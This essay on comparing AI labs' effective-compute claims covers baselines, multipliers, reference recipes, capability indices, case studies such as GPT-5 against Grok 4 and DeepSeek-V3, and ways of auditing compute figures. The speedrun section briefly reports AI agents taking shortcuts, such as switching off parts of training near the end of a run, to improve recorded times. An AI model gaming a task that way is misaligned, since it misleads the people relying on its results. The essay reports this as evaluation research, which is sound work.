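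Patel and Han's two outliers show how much the choice of test matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han think little of what a model learns from patents or code helps with questions in everyday English, and they expect coding benchmarks would have given very different multipliers. The other outlier was the NeoX recipe, which did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP but better on text prediction. The benchmark result may be noise, since NeoX did better on the benchmarks at every smaller budget.

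Some labs also remove training data on purpose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests ways of filtering out training text so that a model learns less about a chosen subject. On that subject, the filtered models improved more slowly with compute than unfiltered ones, so as compute increased, an unfiltered model could match a filtered one with a smaller and smaller fraction of its compute. If one lab removed dangerous biology from its training data and another didn't, a test with many biology questions would make the first lab's recipe look inefficient.

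### Recipes built around particular chips

Labs design their algorithms for the chips they have. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a less powerful chip than the H100, because export controls limited its access to better ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes V3's strong results partly to techniques such as low-precision arithmetic and a form of attention that needs less memory. The value of these techniques depends on the hardware. Multi-query attention, another way to save memory, showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019, because their models were small enough that memory wasn't a problem. By the same reasoning, a lab with plenty of memory on each chip should gain less from multi-query attention than a lab with little.

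A lab's multiplier can also depend on its chips and on whether it measures compute in operations or chip time. Tay and colleagues recorded both the operations each model needed and its speed on Google's chips. One convolutional model (an alternative to the Transformer) needed only about 7% fewer operations per step than a Transformer of similar size, but ran 1.4 times as many steps per second. Its advantage was therefore much larger in chip time than in operations.

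Researchers disagree about whether the multiplier should include techniques that only make the same operations run faster. "On the Origin" treats FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one part of a Transformer, as saving time and energy without changing the number of operations. Sanderson and colleagues, however, included it in the set of techniques for which they measured a combined gain of 3.5x. Willison's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes an essay in which Amodei counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware among the improvements that shift the scaling curve.

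Suppose 1.5x of lab A's 6x multiplier comes from keeping its chips busier. The multiplier is 6 when measured in chip-hours but 4 when measured in operations, because idle chips don't change how many operations the baseline needs. Lab A's physical compute of 10^26 FLOP already includes the extra operations from busier chips, so multiplying it by 6 counts that gain twice. The correct figure is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than lab B's 4.5 × 10^26 even before adjusting for the labs' different baselines.

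### Techniques that only one lab counts as new

A lab's multiplier covers everything it has added since its baseline, including other people's ideas. Suppose lab A's baseline is a dense Transformer and lab B's is already a mixture-of-experts model. If A then adopts mixture-of-experts from the published literature, the gain counts toward A's multiplier but not B's, because B's baseline already includes it. Estimates of that gain in published studies range from 2x to 20x.

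If labs A and B end up with the same recipe, their multipliers can still differ. Suppose A claims 6x and B claims 1.5x only because A's baseline needed four times as much compute as B's. Multiplying the apparent effective compute ratio of 1.33 by the baseline ratio of 0.25 gives 0.33, which is A's physical compute divided by B's.

This follows from a simpler form of the comparison. If a and b are the labs' current recipes and each multiplier is the same at every scale, the baselines cancel:

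A's effective compute / B's effective compute = (C_A / C_B) × C_b(p) / C_a(p)

Only the physical compute and the current recipes remain. We therefore can't tell from A's 6x multiplier whether A is ahead of B without also knowing A's baseline.

Outsiders usually can't tell which published ideas a lab already had. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on human-written examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether the method had already been obvious to the big labs. If a lab was already using it, the publication gave that lab nothing new. If not, adopting it would have raised the lab's next multiplier, and an outsider might have mistaken the gain for the lab's own discovery.

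### Gains from reinforcement learning

Most of the measurements in the last section used pretraining loss, but Patel and Han think much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. A lab that multiplies its total compute by a multiplier measured on pretraining loss makes two errors.

Suppose lab A spent 7 × 10^25 of its 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and the rest on reinforcement learning. Its measurements support an effective compute of 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, a multiplier of 6. The other 1.8 × 10^26 in its headline figure comes from applying that multiplier to reinforcement learning, where nobody measured it. If A has found a much better way to do reinforcement learning, the multiplier will be too low, because the improvement won't show up in pretraining loss.

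It isn't clear what lab A should measure instead. Forethought gives three reasons why the gain from reinforcement learning would be hard to measure at all. Reinforcement learning probably matters most for how well a model handles tasks unlike those it practised, and there is no agreed way to measure that. It also comes last, after many choices about data and pretraining that affect the result. Tests on small models are a poor guide because small models stop improving much earlier than large ones.

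Two labs could therefore have a baseline ratio near 1 for pretraining and a very different one for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning ratio may also change with scale. The Epoch AI essay cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves.

### Whether the leading labs are close enough for it not to matter

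The strongest objection is that these differences are small. Researchers at the leading labs read the same papers and take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and all the labs' recipes descend from the same Transformer. If one lab finds a large improvement, the others soon have it or something like it. The baseline ratio should therefore stay close to 1.

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that several companies could produce good reasoning models. He also judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money. Patel and Han found that public model recipes improved by only 1.24x a year at small scale, so two labs that both kept up with the literature would have similar architectures and optimisers.

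But the reply works only if the ratio is very close to 1. In the example, A's apparent lead disappears if the ratio is below 0.75. If efficiency grows 6x a year, the central estimate for leading labs, B's baseline would need to be only two months newer than A's to erase that lead. A lab that learns of another's improvements after three months has a recipe that is behind by a factor of about 1.6, and after six months by about 2.4. These gaps partly cancel out when each lab has secrets that the other lacks.

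Even if the leading labs use similar recipes, their multipliers are not comparable. If their recipes are almost the same at any given time, A's 6x and B's 1.5x can't both describe progress over the same period, measured in the same way. Most likely, A chose an older baseline. In that case an analyst should ignore both multipliers and compare physical compute, which puts B ahead by 3 to 1. If instead the two baselines were equally efficient, A's current recipe is four times as efficient as B's, so the recipes are not similar. The baselines and the current recipes can both be about equally efficient only if the two multipliers are about equal.

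Similar results don't show that two labs have similar algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best product. If Anthropic's algorithms were sufficiently better, it could win with a modest amount of data and would have no reason to use more. xAI would need far more data to come close. The two models might then perform about equally because xAI's extra data had made up for its worse algorithms.

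GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with an estimated fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this means the current recipes of two leading labs differ fivefold in efficiency. The comparison is weak evidence, because a ratio of two outside compute estimates can easily be wrong by that much. The Epoch AI essay expresses doubt that the difference reflects real progress in software.

The dates of two labs' baselines give only a rough estimate of the ratio between them. Such an estimate assumes that labs with baselines a year apart differ by one year of industry progress. Amodei reasoned this way about DeepSeek. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports that he took a trend of about 4x a year, guessed that DeepSeek-V3 was worse than the American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, and concluded that a cost about 8x lower would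 be normal. With growth of 3x to 10x a year, the same argument makes anything from 6x to 20x normal, so it can't distinguish a lab that is level with the industry from one whose recipe is two or three times better or worse.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the industry's rate of algorithmic progress by assuming that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025. Anson Ho, who led the study, calls the assumption "clearly false" in an Epoch AI essay. The estimate therefore can't be used as evidence that labs have equally good algorithms.

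The assumption can also distort the estimated rate of progress. In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when labs with better algorithms tended to use more data and 93% when they tended to use less. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on an assumed difference between labs, and nobody knows the actual difference.

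Large differences between labs are most likely to persist in their data. Patel and Han attributed most of the gains they measured to data, and used only public datasets. Labs don't usually publish their training data, and according to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Employees who change jobs can take architectural ideas with them far more easily than data.

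Small private improvements can also add up. Epoch AI's guest essay on algorithms quotes Amodei saying that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Five private improvements of 1.2x make a factor of about 2.5 if they multiply fully. Amodei also did not expect parity on reasoning models to last. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him saying that it "will rapidly cease to be true" as companies scale up.

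A baseline ratio within a factor of 2 or 3 of 1 seems a reasonable guess for two leading American labs whose baselines date from the same time, but nobody seems to have measured it. The most direct evidence would come from training both labs' baselines at several sizes and scoring them on the same test. Disclosed training compute for pairs of models with similar scores would also help, because it would show how far apart the labs' current recipes are.

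Internal records could show how long labs take to adopt one another's methods. If a lab's records showed that it had most of a rival's techniques before the rival published them, the case that labs converge, at least on techniques, would be much stronger. People who have worked at both labs may already know, but their contracts probably forbid them to say.

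## Comparing two labs against a common reference

The baseline ratio cancels out if both labs measure their models against the same recipe. An analyst could train a public reference recipe or use a line fitted to a capability index instead. If both labs agreed, a single party could also train their recipes side by side, which would remove the need for a reference.

### One frozen reference recipe

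A reference recipe is a complete public specification for training a model: the architecture, data, tokenizer, optimiser and settings, with rules for scaling them up. Someone trains it at several sizes and publishes the scaling curve. Each lab then scores its own model on the same test and reads off how much compute the reference would have needed. If R is the reference and p_A and p_B are the two models' performance, then

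A's effective compute / B's effective compute = C_R(p_A) / C_R(p_B)

Neither lab's old baseline appears in the formula. Physical compute doesn't appear either, though a lab needs it to work out its multiplier.

Labs A and B from the last section spent 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the reference's remaining loss is x^(−0.15), where x is compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, and that A's model has a remaining loss of 0.42 and B's has 0.40. The reference would need 3.25 × 10^26 FLOP to match A and 4.5 × 10^26 to match B, so B has about 1.4 times as much effective compute as A. Dividing by the compute each lab spent gives multipliers of 3.25 for A and 1.5 for B, both relative to the same reference.

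Nobody would train the reference at 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP just to draw a curve, so the upper part of the curve has to be extrapolated from smaller runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a thousand H100 chips for a month at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $1.5 million at the $1.90 to $2.20 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for renting an H100.

Extrapolation error affects the labs' individual figures much more than the ratio between them. If the reference's true exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, A's effective compute would be 4.9 × 10^26 and B's 7.0 × 10^26. Both figures rise by more than half, but the ratio only moves from 1.38 to 1.42. Most of the error cancels because two models of similar quality lie on nearly the same stretch of the curve. Error from a badly tuned reference also mostly cancels, since it inflates both labs' multipliers by a similar factor.

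The method works less well as the reference ages. Eventually a new model does things that the old recipe couldn't do at any size, and C_R(p) becomes meaningless, as it did for 88% accuracy on ImageNet. The organisers could replace the reference every year or two and train the old and new ones side by side to link the two scales. But if the gain from one reference to the next depends on compute, the link holds only at the sizes they trained.

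The reference also needs a stage of reinforcement learning. Without it, every lab would have an enormous multiplier on a test of mathematical reasoning, because the reference would need an unrealistic amount of pretraining to match the labs' scores. But reinforcement learning would be much harder to specify than pretraining, and the organisers would have to publish the training tasks, which labs could then train on.

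### Reading effective compute off a capability index

The index in the Rosetta Stone paper can stand in for a trained reference, because within one recipe a model's score rises with the logarithm of its training compute, with slope k. If S_A and S_B are the two models' scores, then

A's effective compute / B's effective compute = exp((S_A − S_B) / k)

The quality of the reference recipe cancels out, so the comparison needs only the two scores and the slope. Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 a score of 2.51. With their average slope of 0.168, GPT-5 has about 2.3x the effective compute of Grok 4. Their lowest slope, 0.12, gives 3.2x, and their slope of 0.22, fitted to all models at once, gives 1.9x.

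That is a narrow range for a method whose yearly growth estimates ran from 1x to 50x. The slope has little effect here because the scores are close together, but its effect grows with the gap between scores. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, so GPT-5's implied effective compute is 28x GPT-4.5's with the average slope, and between 13x and 106x across the same range of slopes.

Errors in the scores matter more when comparing close competitors. To check for gaming, Ho and colleagues fitted their model separately to benchmarks that developers report publicly and to benchmarks that they don't. Scores were 0.12 higher on the publicly reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant and corresponds to only a few months of progress, but it is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. If this kind of effect had raised GPT-5's score by 0.12 and left Grok 4's unchanged, correcting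 for it would shrink GPT-5's advantage in effective compute from 2.3x to 1.1x.

A single score also hides what each lab is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The weights in the index also depend partly on how the benchmarks happen to be divided, since splitting one into two similar ones would double its influence.

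The choice of index can reverse the order of the leading models. On the index that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports for September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Any positive slope therefore gives Astra more effective compute on the first index and less on the second.

Distillation causes a different kind of error. Epoch AI notes that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models, since distillation only helps a lab catch up. A lab that distills would score high on the index, which would be misleading about what it could train next.

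### Training both recipes side by side

The most direct method is for one party to train lab A's and lab B's current recipes at the same sizes and score them on the same test. "On the Origin" did this with the LSTM and the Transformer. This gives the ratio C_b(p) / C_a(p) from the last section, which the party then multiplies by the ratio of the labs' physical compute to get the ratio of their effective compute.

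Suppose the party trains each recipe at four sizes, each four times larger than the last, up to 10^24 FLOP. The eight runs take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than 3% of lab A's final run and would cost roughly $4 million at the same rental prices.

The party would still have to extrapolate a hundredfold to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the ratio between the recipes changes by 1.1x for every tenfold increase in compute, as it did for the old and new Transformers, the result will be off by a factor of 1.2. If it changes by 1.36x, as in the last section's invented example, the result will be off by a factor of 1.85. Both errors are smaller than the plausible error in the baseline ratio.

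There is some disagreement about how informative such mid-sized tests are. Henry Josephson doubted in a guest essay for Epoch AI that small tests could reveal the largest advances, but he thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give leading labs enough signal to spot promising techniques. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, is less optimistic, and is quoted in the Epoch AI essay on software progress as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

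This is difficult in practice because both labs would have to hand over complete recipes, including their data, and someone would then have to make the recipes run properly on unfamiliar hardware. If the engineers doing this know one lab's chips better than the other's, that lab's recipe will look better than it should. Such a run would also give little information about reinforcement learning unless the labs hand over their training tasks too.

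### Speedruns as small working models

Hobbyists and researchers already run small contests that work like a shared reference. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a language model in the least time on eight H100 chips, stopping when its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The contest began in May 2024 with a model of 124 million parameters that took 45 minutes to train. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the speedup had reached 33x over 82 records a few months later.

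Contestants timed on the same chips can be compared without knowing the ratio between their baselines. Suppose one contestant has sped up their code by 10x, from 30 minutes to 3, and another has sped up theirs by 3x, from 6 minutes to 2. The second has the smaller multiplier but the better recipe, because it finishes in 2 minutes rather than 3.

The records also avoid the problem of multiplying separately measured gains, because each contestant starts from the previous record and measures the whole recipe. METR split the 31x speedup by the source of the ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and contestants' own inventions 1.6x, which multiply to about 32x. So most of the speedup came from catching up with published research. A lab with an old baseline could similarly build up a large multiplier without discovering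 anything.

The choice of unit still matters. One record came from upgrading a software library, and another, a 30% speedup, came from adopting a new one. These changes can make chips do the same operations faster, which improves results in a contest timed in minutes but might not reduce the number of operations.

METR cites two analyses of the total gain since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707x speedup on fixed hardware, and Hans Gundlach, the first author of "On the Origin", estimates a 75x reduction in cost. Both put the gain measured in operations at 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or about 27x to 41x over seven years. Two labs that made the same progress could therefore report 707x and 41x if one measured speedup on fixed hardware and the other measured operations.

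Noise is another problem, even though anyone can repeat a run at this scale in two minutes. In July, METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve on record 78. The agents' best recorded times overstated their progress, because an agent that tries hundreds of variants will keep some that were just lucky. When METR ran the final versions again, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared entirely. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder. Some agents also took shortcuts, such as switching off parts of training just before the end of the run.

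A frontier lab faces the same selection effect when it tries many techniques and keeps the ones that look best, and it can't repeat its final run fifty times to check.

Narrower contests isolate one component. On the speedrun's optimiser track, contestants may change only the optimiser, the training schedule, the initial parameter values and some other settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours and 10,000 runs to cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement. A step count is a poor measure of compute when one optimiser uses more compute per step than another.

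AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also tests training algorithms with the models and data held fixed. Unlike the speedrun, it covers several kinds of task, such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation. It times how long each algorithm takes to reach a set target on each task, and its tuning rules prevent entrants from winning just by searching harder for good settings. A reference recipe for frontier labs would need similar rules, since "On the Origin" found that one badly chosen setting could set an LSTM back by a factor of eight.

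Neither contest reliably shows which lab would win at frontier scale. A speedrun of 1.43 minutes on eight H100s takes at most 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so a 10^26 FLOP run is more than a hundred million times larger. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion, especially a mixture-of-experts model. Such a contest would miss techniques that help only in large runs and could reward tricks that work only in tiny ones. The speedrun also fixes the data and leaves out reinforcement learning, though those two may account for most of the recent differences between labs.

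Some speedrun results do carry over to larger scale. A contestant introduced the Muon optimiser in the third record, and developers later used it in two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Muon is the only one of the 77 records that METR's classification gives as an example of a breakthrough, and we can't infer from one success how many of the others would work at that scale.

### GPT-5 and Grok 4

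If GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, as Epoch AI judged, OpenAI's recipe was five times as efficient as xAI's. Industry progress can't explain the gap, because the models came out a month apart and efficiency growth of 6x a year amounts to only 1.16x in a month.

The compute estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put GPT-5 at about 10^26. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up, and says xAI's public statements are often vague. Together, the two estimates imply that the chips ran at 57% of peak speed, above the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical. At 40%, the same chip-hours give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the total is 2.2 × 10^26.

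The comparison also depends on the claim that the two models performed equally, and an error in that claim may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The capability index puts GPT-5 ahead by 2.3x in effective compute. If that lead is real, OpenAI's recipe was more than eleven times as efficient.

| Change to the assumptions | OpenAI's efficiency advantage over xAI |
|---|---|
| None: equal performance, 5 × 10^26 against 10^26 FLOP | 5x |
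| GPT-5's higher index score reflects a real lead | 11.5x |
| Grok 4's chips ran at 40% of peak speed | 3.5x |
| Half of Grok 4's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the rest ran at 40% | 2.2x |
| The last assumption holds and GPT-5 took twice the estimated compute | 1.1x |

So OpenAI's recipe was probably more efficient than xAI's, but the size of the advantage is unclear. It may also be due more to weak algorithms at xAI than to strong ones at OpenAI. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argued that some developers, including xAI with Grok 3, had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Other labs will all look efficient when compared with such a model.

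GPT-5's low compute has a plausible explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI applied its extra post-training to a smaller model, and reasoning techniques made up for the smaller size by cutting the pretraining compute needed by roughly a factor of ten. Epoch AI cautions that this figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. It also raises the possibility that a larger model could generate training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did that, counting 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger model would close the gap with Grok 4. The counting rules described earlier would exclude the larger model, so the 5x gap would remain, but it would partly reflect OpenAI having already trained a larger model.

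### DeepSeek-V3 and the expected trend

In January 2025 many commentators treated DeepSeek-V3 as proof that a Chinese company had found a far cheaper way to train models. Amodei disputed this in an essay on his own website, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He praised DeepSeek's engineering, but argued that a model trained so much later ought to be much cheaper. His reasoning comes down to a formula:

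expected cost advantage = (yearly efficiency growth)^(years elapsed) × quality gap

With his figures of 4x, one year and 2x, the expected cost advantage is 8x. He accepted DeepSeek's figure of $6 million for the final run and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the real advantage was 5x, less than expected. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

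The gap of a year is longer than the 7 to 10 months that Amodei gives elsewhere in the essay. With the shorter gap and his other two numbers unchanged, the expected advantage is 4.5x to 6.3x. A cost of $30 million for Sonnet still puts DeepSeek roughly on the trend, but a cost of $50 million puts it above. He chose not to publish the exact figure, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek beat the trend.

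The growth rate matters even more. Amodei says his team estimated it at 1.68x a year in 2020, and he guesses that it has risen a lot since then. At the old rate, an advantage of only about 3x would have been normal, and DeepSeek would look like a leap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects both Amodei's and Epoch AI's claims of rapid exponential efficiency growth, although its author admits to being far from an expert. Someone who agrees with that post shouldn't accept Amodei's argument about DeepSeek.

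The result also depends on which model DeepSeek is compared with. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes V3 as the best open pretrained model of its time and reports that it used 10x less compute than the next best, Llama 3. The largest Llama 3 model came out five months before V3. At 4x a year, five months of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed by 1.8x, so V3 was at least five times more efficient than the trend would predict from Llama 3.

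Both comparisons can be right if DeepSeek's recipe was far more efficient than Meta's and about level with Anthropic's. Anthropic's would then also have been far more efficient than Meta's. The commenter who criticised Grok 3 also counted Llama among the inefficient models. Amodei's argument supports the claim that DeepSeek hadn't overtaken the best American labs, but it provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek had overtaken the other labs.

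### Combining the errors

When an analyst compares labs that used different baselines, the answer combines five uncertain numbers: each lab's physical compute, each lab's multiplier and the baseline ratio. Suppose the analyst knows each lab's compute to within a factor of 1.5, each multiplier to within a factor of 2 and the baseline ratio to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

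ln U = √(2 (ln 1.5)² + 2 (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.58

The uncertainty factor of the result, U, is then about 4.9. If the analyst's best estimate is that lab A has 1.5x as much effective compute as lab B, the plausible range is 0.3x to 7.3x. If all the uncertainty factors represent 90% intervals, the chance that A is ahead is about two in three.

The table shows how much the analyst would gain by learning some of the numbers exactly.

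| Numbers known exactly | Uncertainty factor | Range around 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 0.3 to 7.3 |
| Both labs' physical compute | 4.4 | 0.3 to 6.5 |
| Both multipliers | 3.5 | 0.4 to 5.2 |
| The baseline ratio | 3.1 | 0.5 to 4.7 |

Learning the baseline ratio reduces the uncertainty most. Perfect operation counts barely reduce it, even though regulators and outside researchers have worked hardest to standardise them. These counts matter more to an outsider who has to guess them. If each lab's compute is uncertain by a factor of 3, which is what Epoch AI's "confident" label means, the overall uncertainty rises from 4.9 to 8.5.

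Training both recipes side by side reduces the uncertainty more than any row of the table. If it measures the relative efficiency of the labs' current recipes to within a factor of 1.5, that measurement replaces both multipliers and the baseline ratio, and the overall uncertainty falls to a factor of 2. The range around the estimate of 1.5 is then 0.7 to 3.0, so B could still be ahead.

The errors may not be independent, and correlation between them could make the combined error smaller or larger. If both labs overstate their multipliers by the same factor, perhaps because both neglect to tune their old recipes, those errors cancel. If all five errors favour the same lab, they multiply to 27x. A lab that wants to look ahead or behind has some control over its compute count and its multiplier, so errors in self-reported figures may push the comparison in the same direction.

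If effective compute grows 35x a year, as Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, an uncertainty factor of 4.9 is equivalent to a little over five months of growth. A comparison this uncertain could detect a lead of half a year, but not one of three months. With slower growth, the smallest detectable lead would be longer.

### Whether measured capability makes the figure redundant

A reference recipe or a capability index requires both models' test scores, and someone who has the scores already knows which model is better. Converting them to effective compute adds an uncertain slope and can't change the order. If the aim is to judge how dangerous or useful two finished models are, testing them directly is simpler and more accurate.

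This objection is mostly right for models that anyone can test. The conversion does put the gap in a practical unit, since a lab that is behind by 2.3x could in principle catch up by training its current recipe with at least 2.3x more compute. A difference of 0.14 on an index doesn't show how much more compute the lab would need. But a rough conversion is enough for that purpose, and it wouldn't justify building a system of audits.

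However, a lab can state a compute figure before a run, when there is no model to test. Evidence from models' capabilities is "intrinsically a lagging metric", as METR puts it in its July post, because it appears only once a model has the capability. A lab that has reserved its chips knows roughly how many operations it will use, and it can measure its multiplier in smaller runs. If the multiplier is right to within a factor of 2, the slope of 0.168 implies that the finished model's index score should be within about 0.12 of the forecast. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year, so that is two or three months of progress. A forecast that precise would help a lab decide when to prepare its safeguards.

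That forecast only involves the lab's own recipes, but comparing two labs' planned runs brings back the other errors. A factor of 4.9 corresponds to about 0.27 on the index, or nearly six months of progress, which is more than the gap between most leading labs. A forecast made before the run also can't account for techniques the lab adds later.

An analyst who expected GPT-5 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and who measured efficiency on pretraining alone, would have been wrong about the compute and missed the source of the improvement. The largest training runs also did not reliably produce the best models. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating rival labs' best models on benchmarks.

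The reply therefore holds for models that a lab is still planning or training, and for models that it keeps private. For these models, a figure that is uncertain by a factor of five may be all that an outsider can get. Once both labs allow outsiders to test their models, the test results should replace that figure.

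## Checking a lab's figure from the inside

A lab that reports an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 FLOP is claiming that it used a certain number of operations and that its baseline recipe would have needed several times as many to train an equally capable model. An examiner inside the company can check the first claim mostly from existing records. The second is harder to check because it depends on which experiments the lab chose to run and how it chose to fit the curves.

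The second claim also deserves more of the examiner's time, because errors in the multipliers blurred the last section's comparison more than errors in the operation counts did.

### Physical compute

The lab's own logs are the easiest evidence to get. The software that assigns jobs to chips records how many chips each job used and for how long. Nvidia's monitoring tools can also record how much of the time a chip's arithmetic units were busy. Together, these records provide an independent check on the compute count calculated from the model's architecture. The examiner still has to decide which jobs belong to the model, based on the counting rules.

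Electricity records give a cruder check. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours (for example, 50,000 chips for 58 days) and about 100 gigawatt-hours. Even if the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed the whole time, they would need about 39 gigawatt-hours, so a lab whose data centre used only 30 gigawatt-hours during the run can't have done that many 16-bit operations on those chips.

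Power records are much less useful for catching a lab that reports too little compute. Final runs are a small part of a lab's R&D compute, so its annual electricity bill would be consistent with a final run several times larger than the one it reported.

Researchers have proposed stronger methods for cases where nobody trusts the developer. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let governments enforce rules on large training runs. It has three parts:

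1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of AI chips, so that nobody can build a large cluster outside the system.

The inspector wouldn't have to visit every chip, because a large run uses many of them. If a hidden run used a tenth of a company's chips, a random sample of 50 would include at least one chip from that run 99.5% of the time.

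The second part needs a way to test the developer's account of a run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes such tests. The developer hands over the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals, and the inspector repeats some stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights, which makes it harder to secretly start from a heavily trained model. Another test checks recent data, because a model briefly does better on data it has just seen. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on the data that the developer says came just before it, the record is probably false. In experiments, these checks caught all the attacks known from earlier work on proofs of training.

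Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector has to sample. If a developer has divided a run into 1,000 equal stretches and forged 5% of them, a random check of 60 will include at least one forged stretch about 95% of the time. Checking 60 stretches takes 6% of the run's compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $9 million at the rental prices used earlier.

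A record that passes these tests shows how large the model was and how many tokens it processed, which is enough to calculate the number of operations in that run. It doesn't cover compute used elsewhere. If the lab generated synthetic data on another cluster, or trained a teacher model last year, the record contains only the resulting text. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute may go into generating attempts on separate chips, so the inspector would need records from those chips as well.

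Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They point out that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

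Much of this is designed for states that suspect each other of cheating, and is unnecessary for an examiner whom the lab has invited in. Job logs, chip counters and reruns of a few stretches of training would probably establish the operation count to well within the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

### The multiplier

An examiner of the multiplier needs four things:

- **The baseline recipe**, complete enough to run, with its date and a record of how much tuning it received.
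- **The scaling runs** for both recipes, at every size, including repeated runs.
- **The fitted curves**, with the assumptions behind them and the range of sizes they cover.
- **The failed comparisons**, meaning the tests in which the new recipe gained little or nothing.

A lab is most likely to leave out the last of these, perhaps without meaning to deceive, since people rarely write up experiments that didn't work.

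To see how much each one matters, suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and its baseline has this scaling curve, where x is compute in units of 10^24 FLOP:

L = 1.8 + x^(−0.15)

The new model has a loss of 2.207. The baseline would need 4 × 10^26 FLOP (x = 400) to match it, so the true multiplier is 4. The new recipe's curve is slightly steeper than the baseline's, with an exponent of 0.16. The lab has never trained its baseline with more than 10^24 FLOP, so it has to extrapolate. Suppose also that the gain is 9x on coding tests and 2x on science tests.

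| What the lab does | Multiplier it reports | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes both recipes equally and fits the right curve | 4.0 | |
| Leaves a bad setting in the baseline that raises its remaining loss by 5% | 5.5 | Tuning history of both recipes |
| Leaves a worse one that raises it by 10% | 7.6 | Tuning history of both recipes |
| Measures the gain at 10^22 FLOP and applies it to the full run | 2.2 | Runs at larger sizes |
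| Assumes that the loss no compute can remove is 1.7 instead of 1.8 | 2.5 | Fits with other values |
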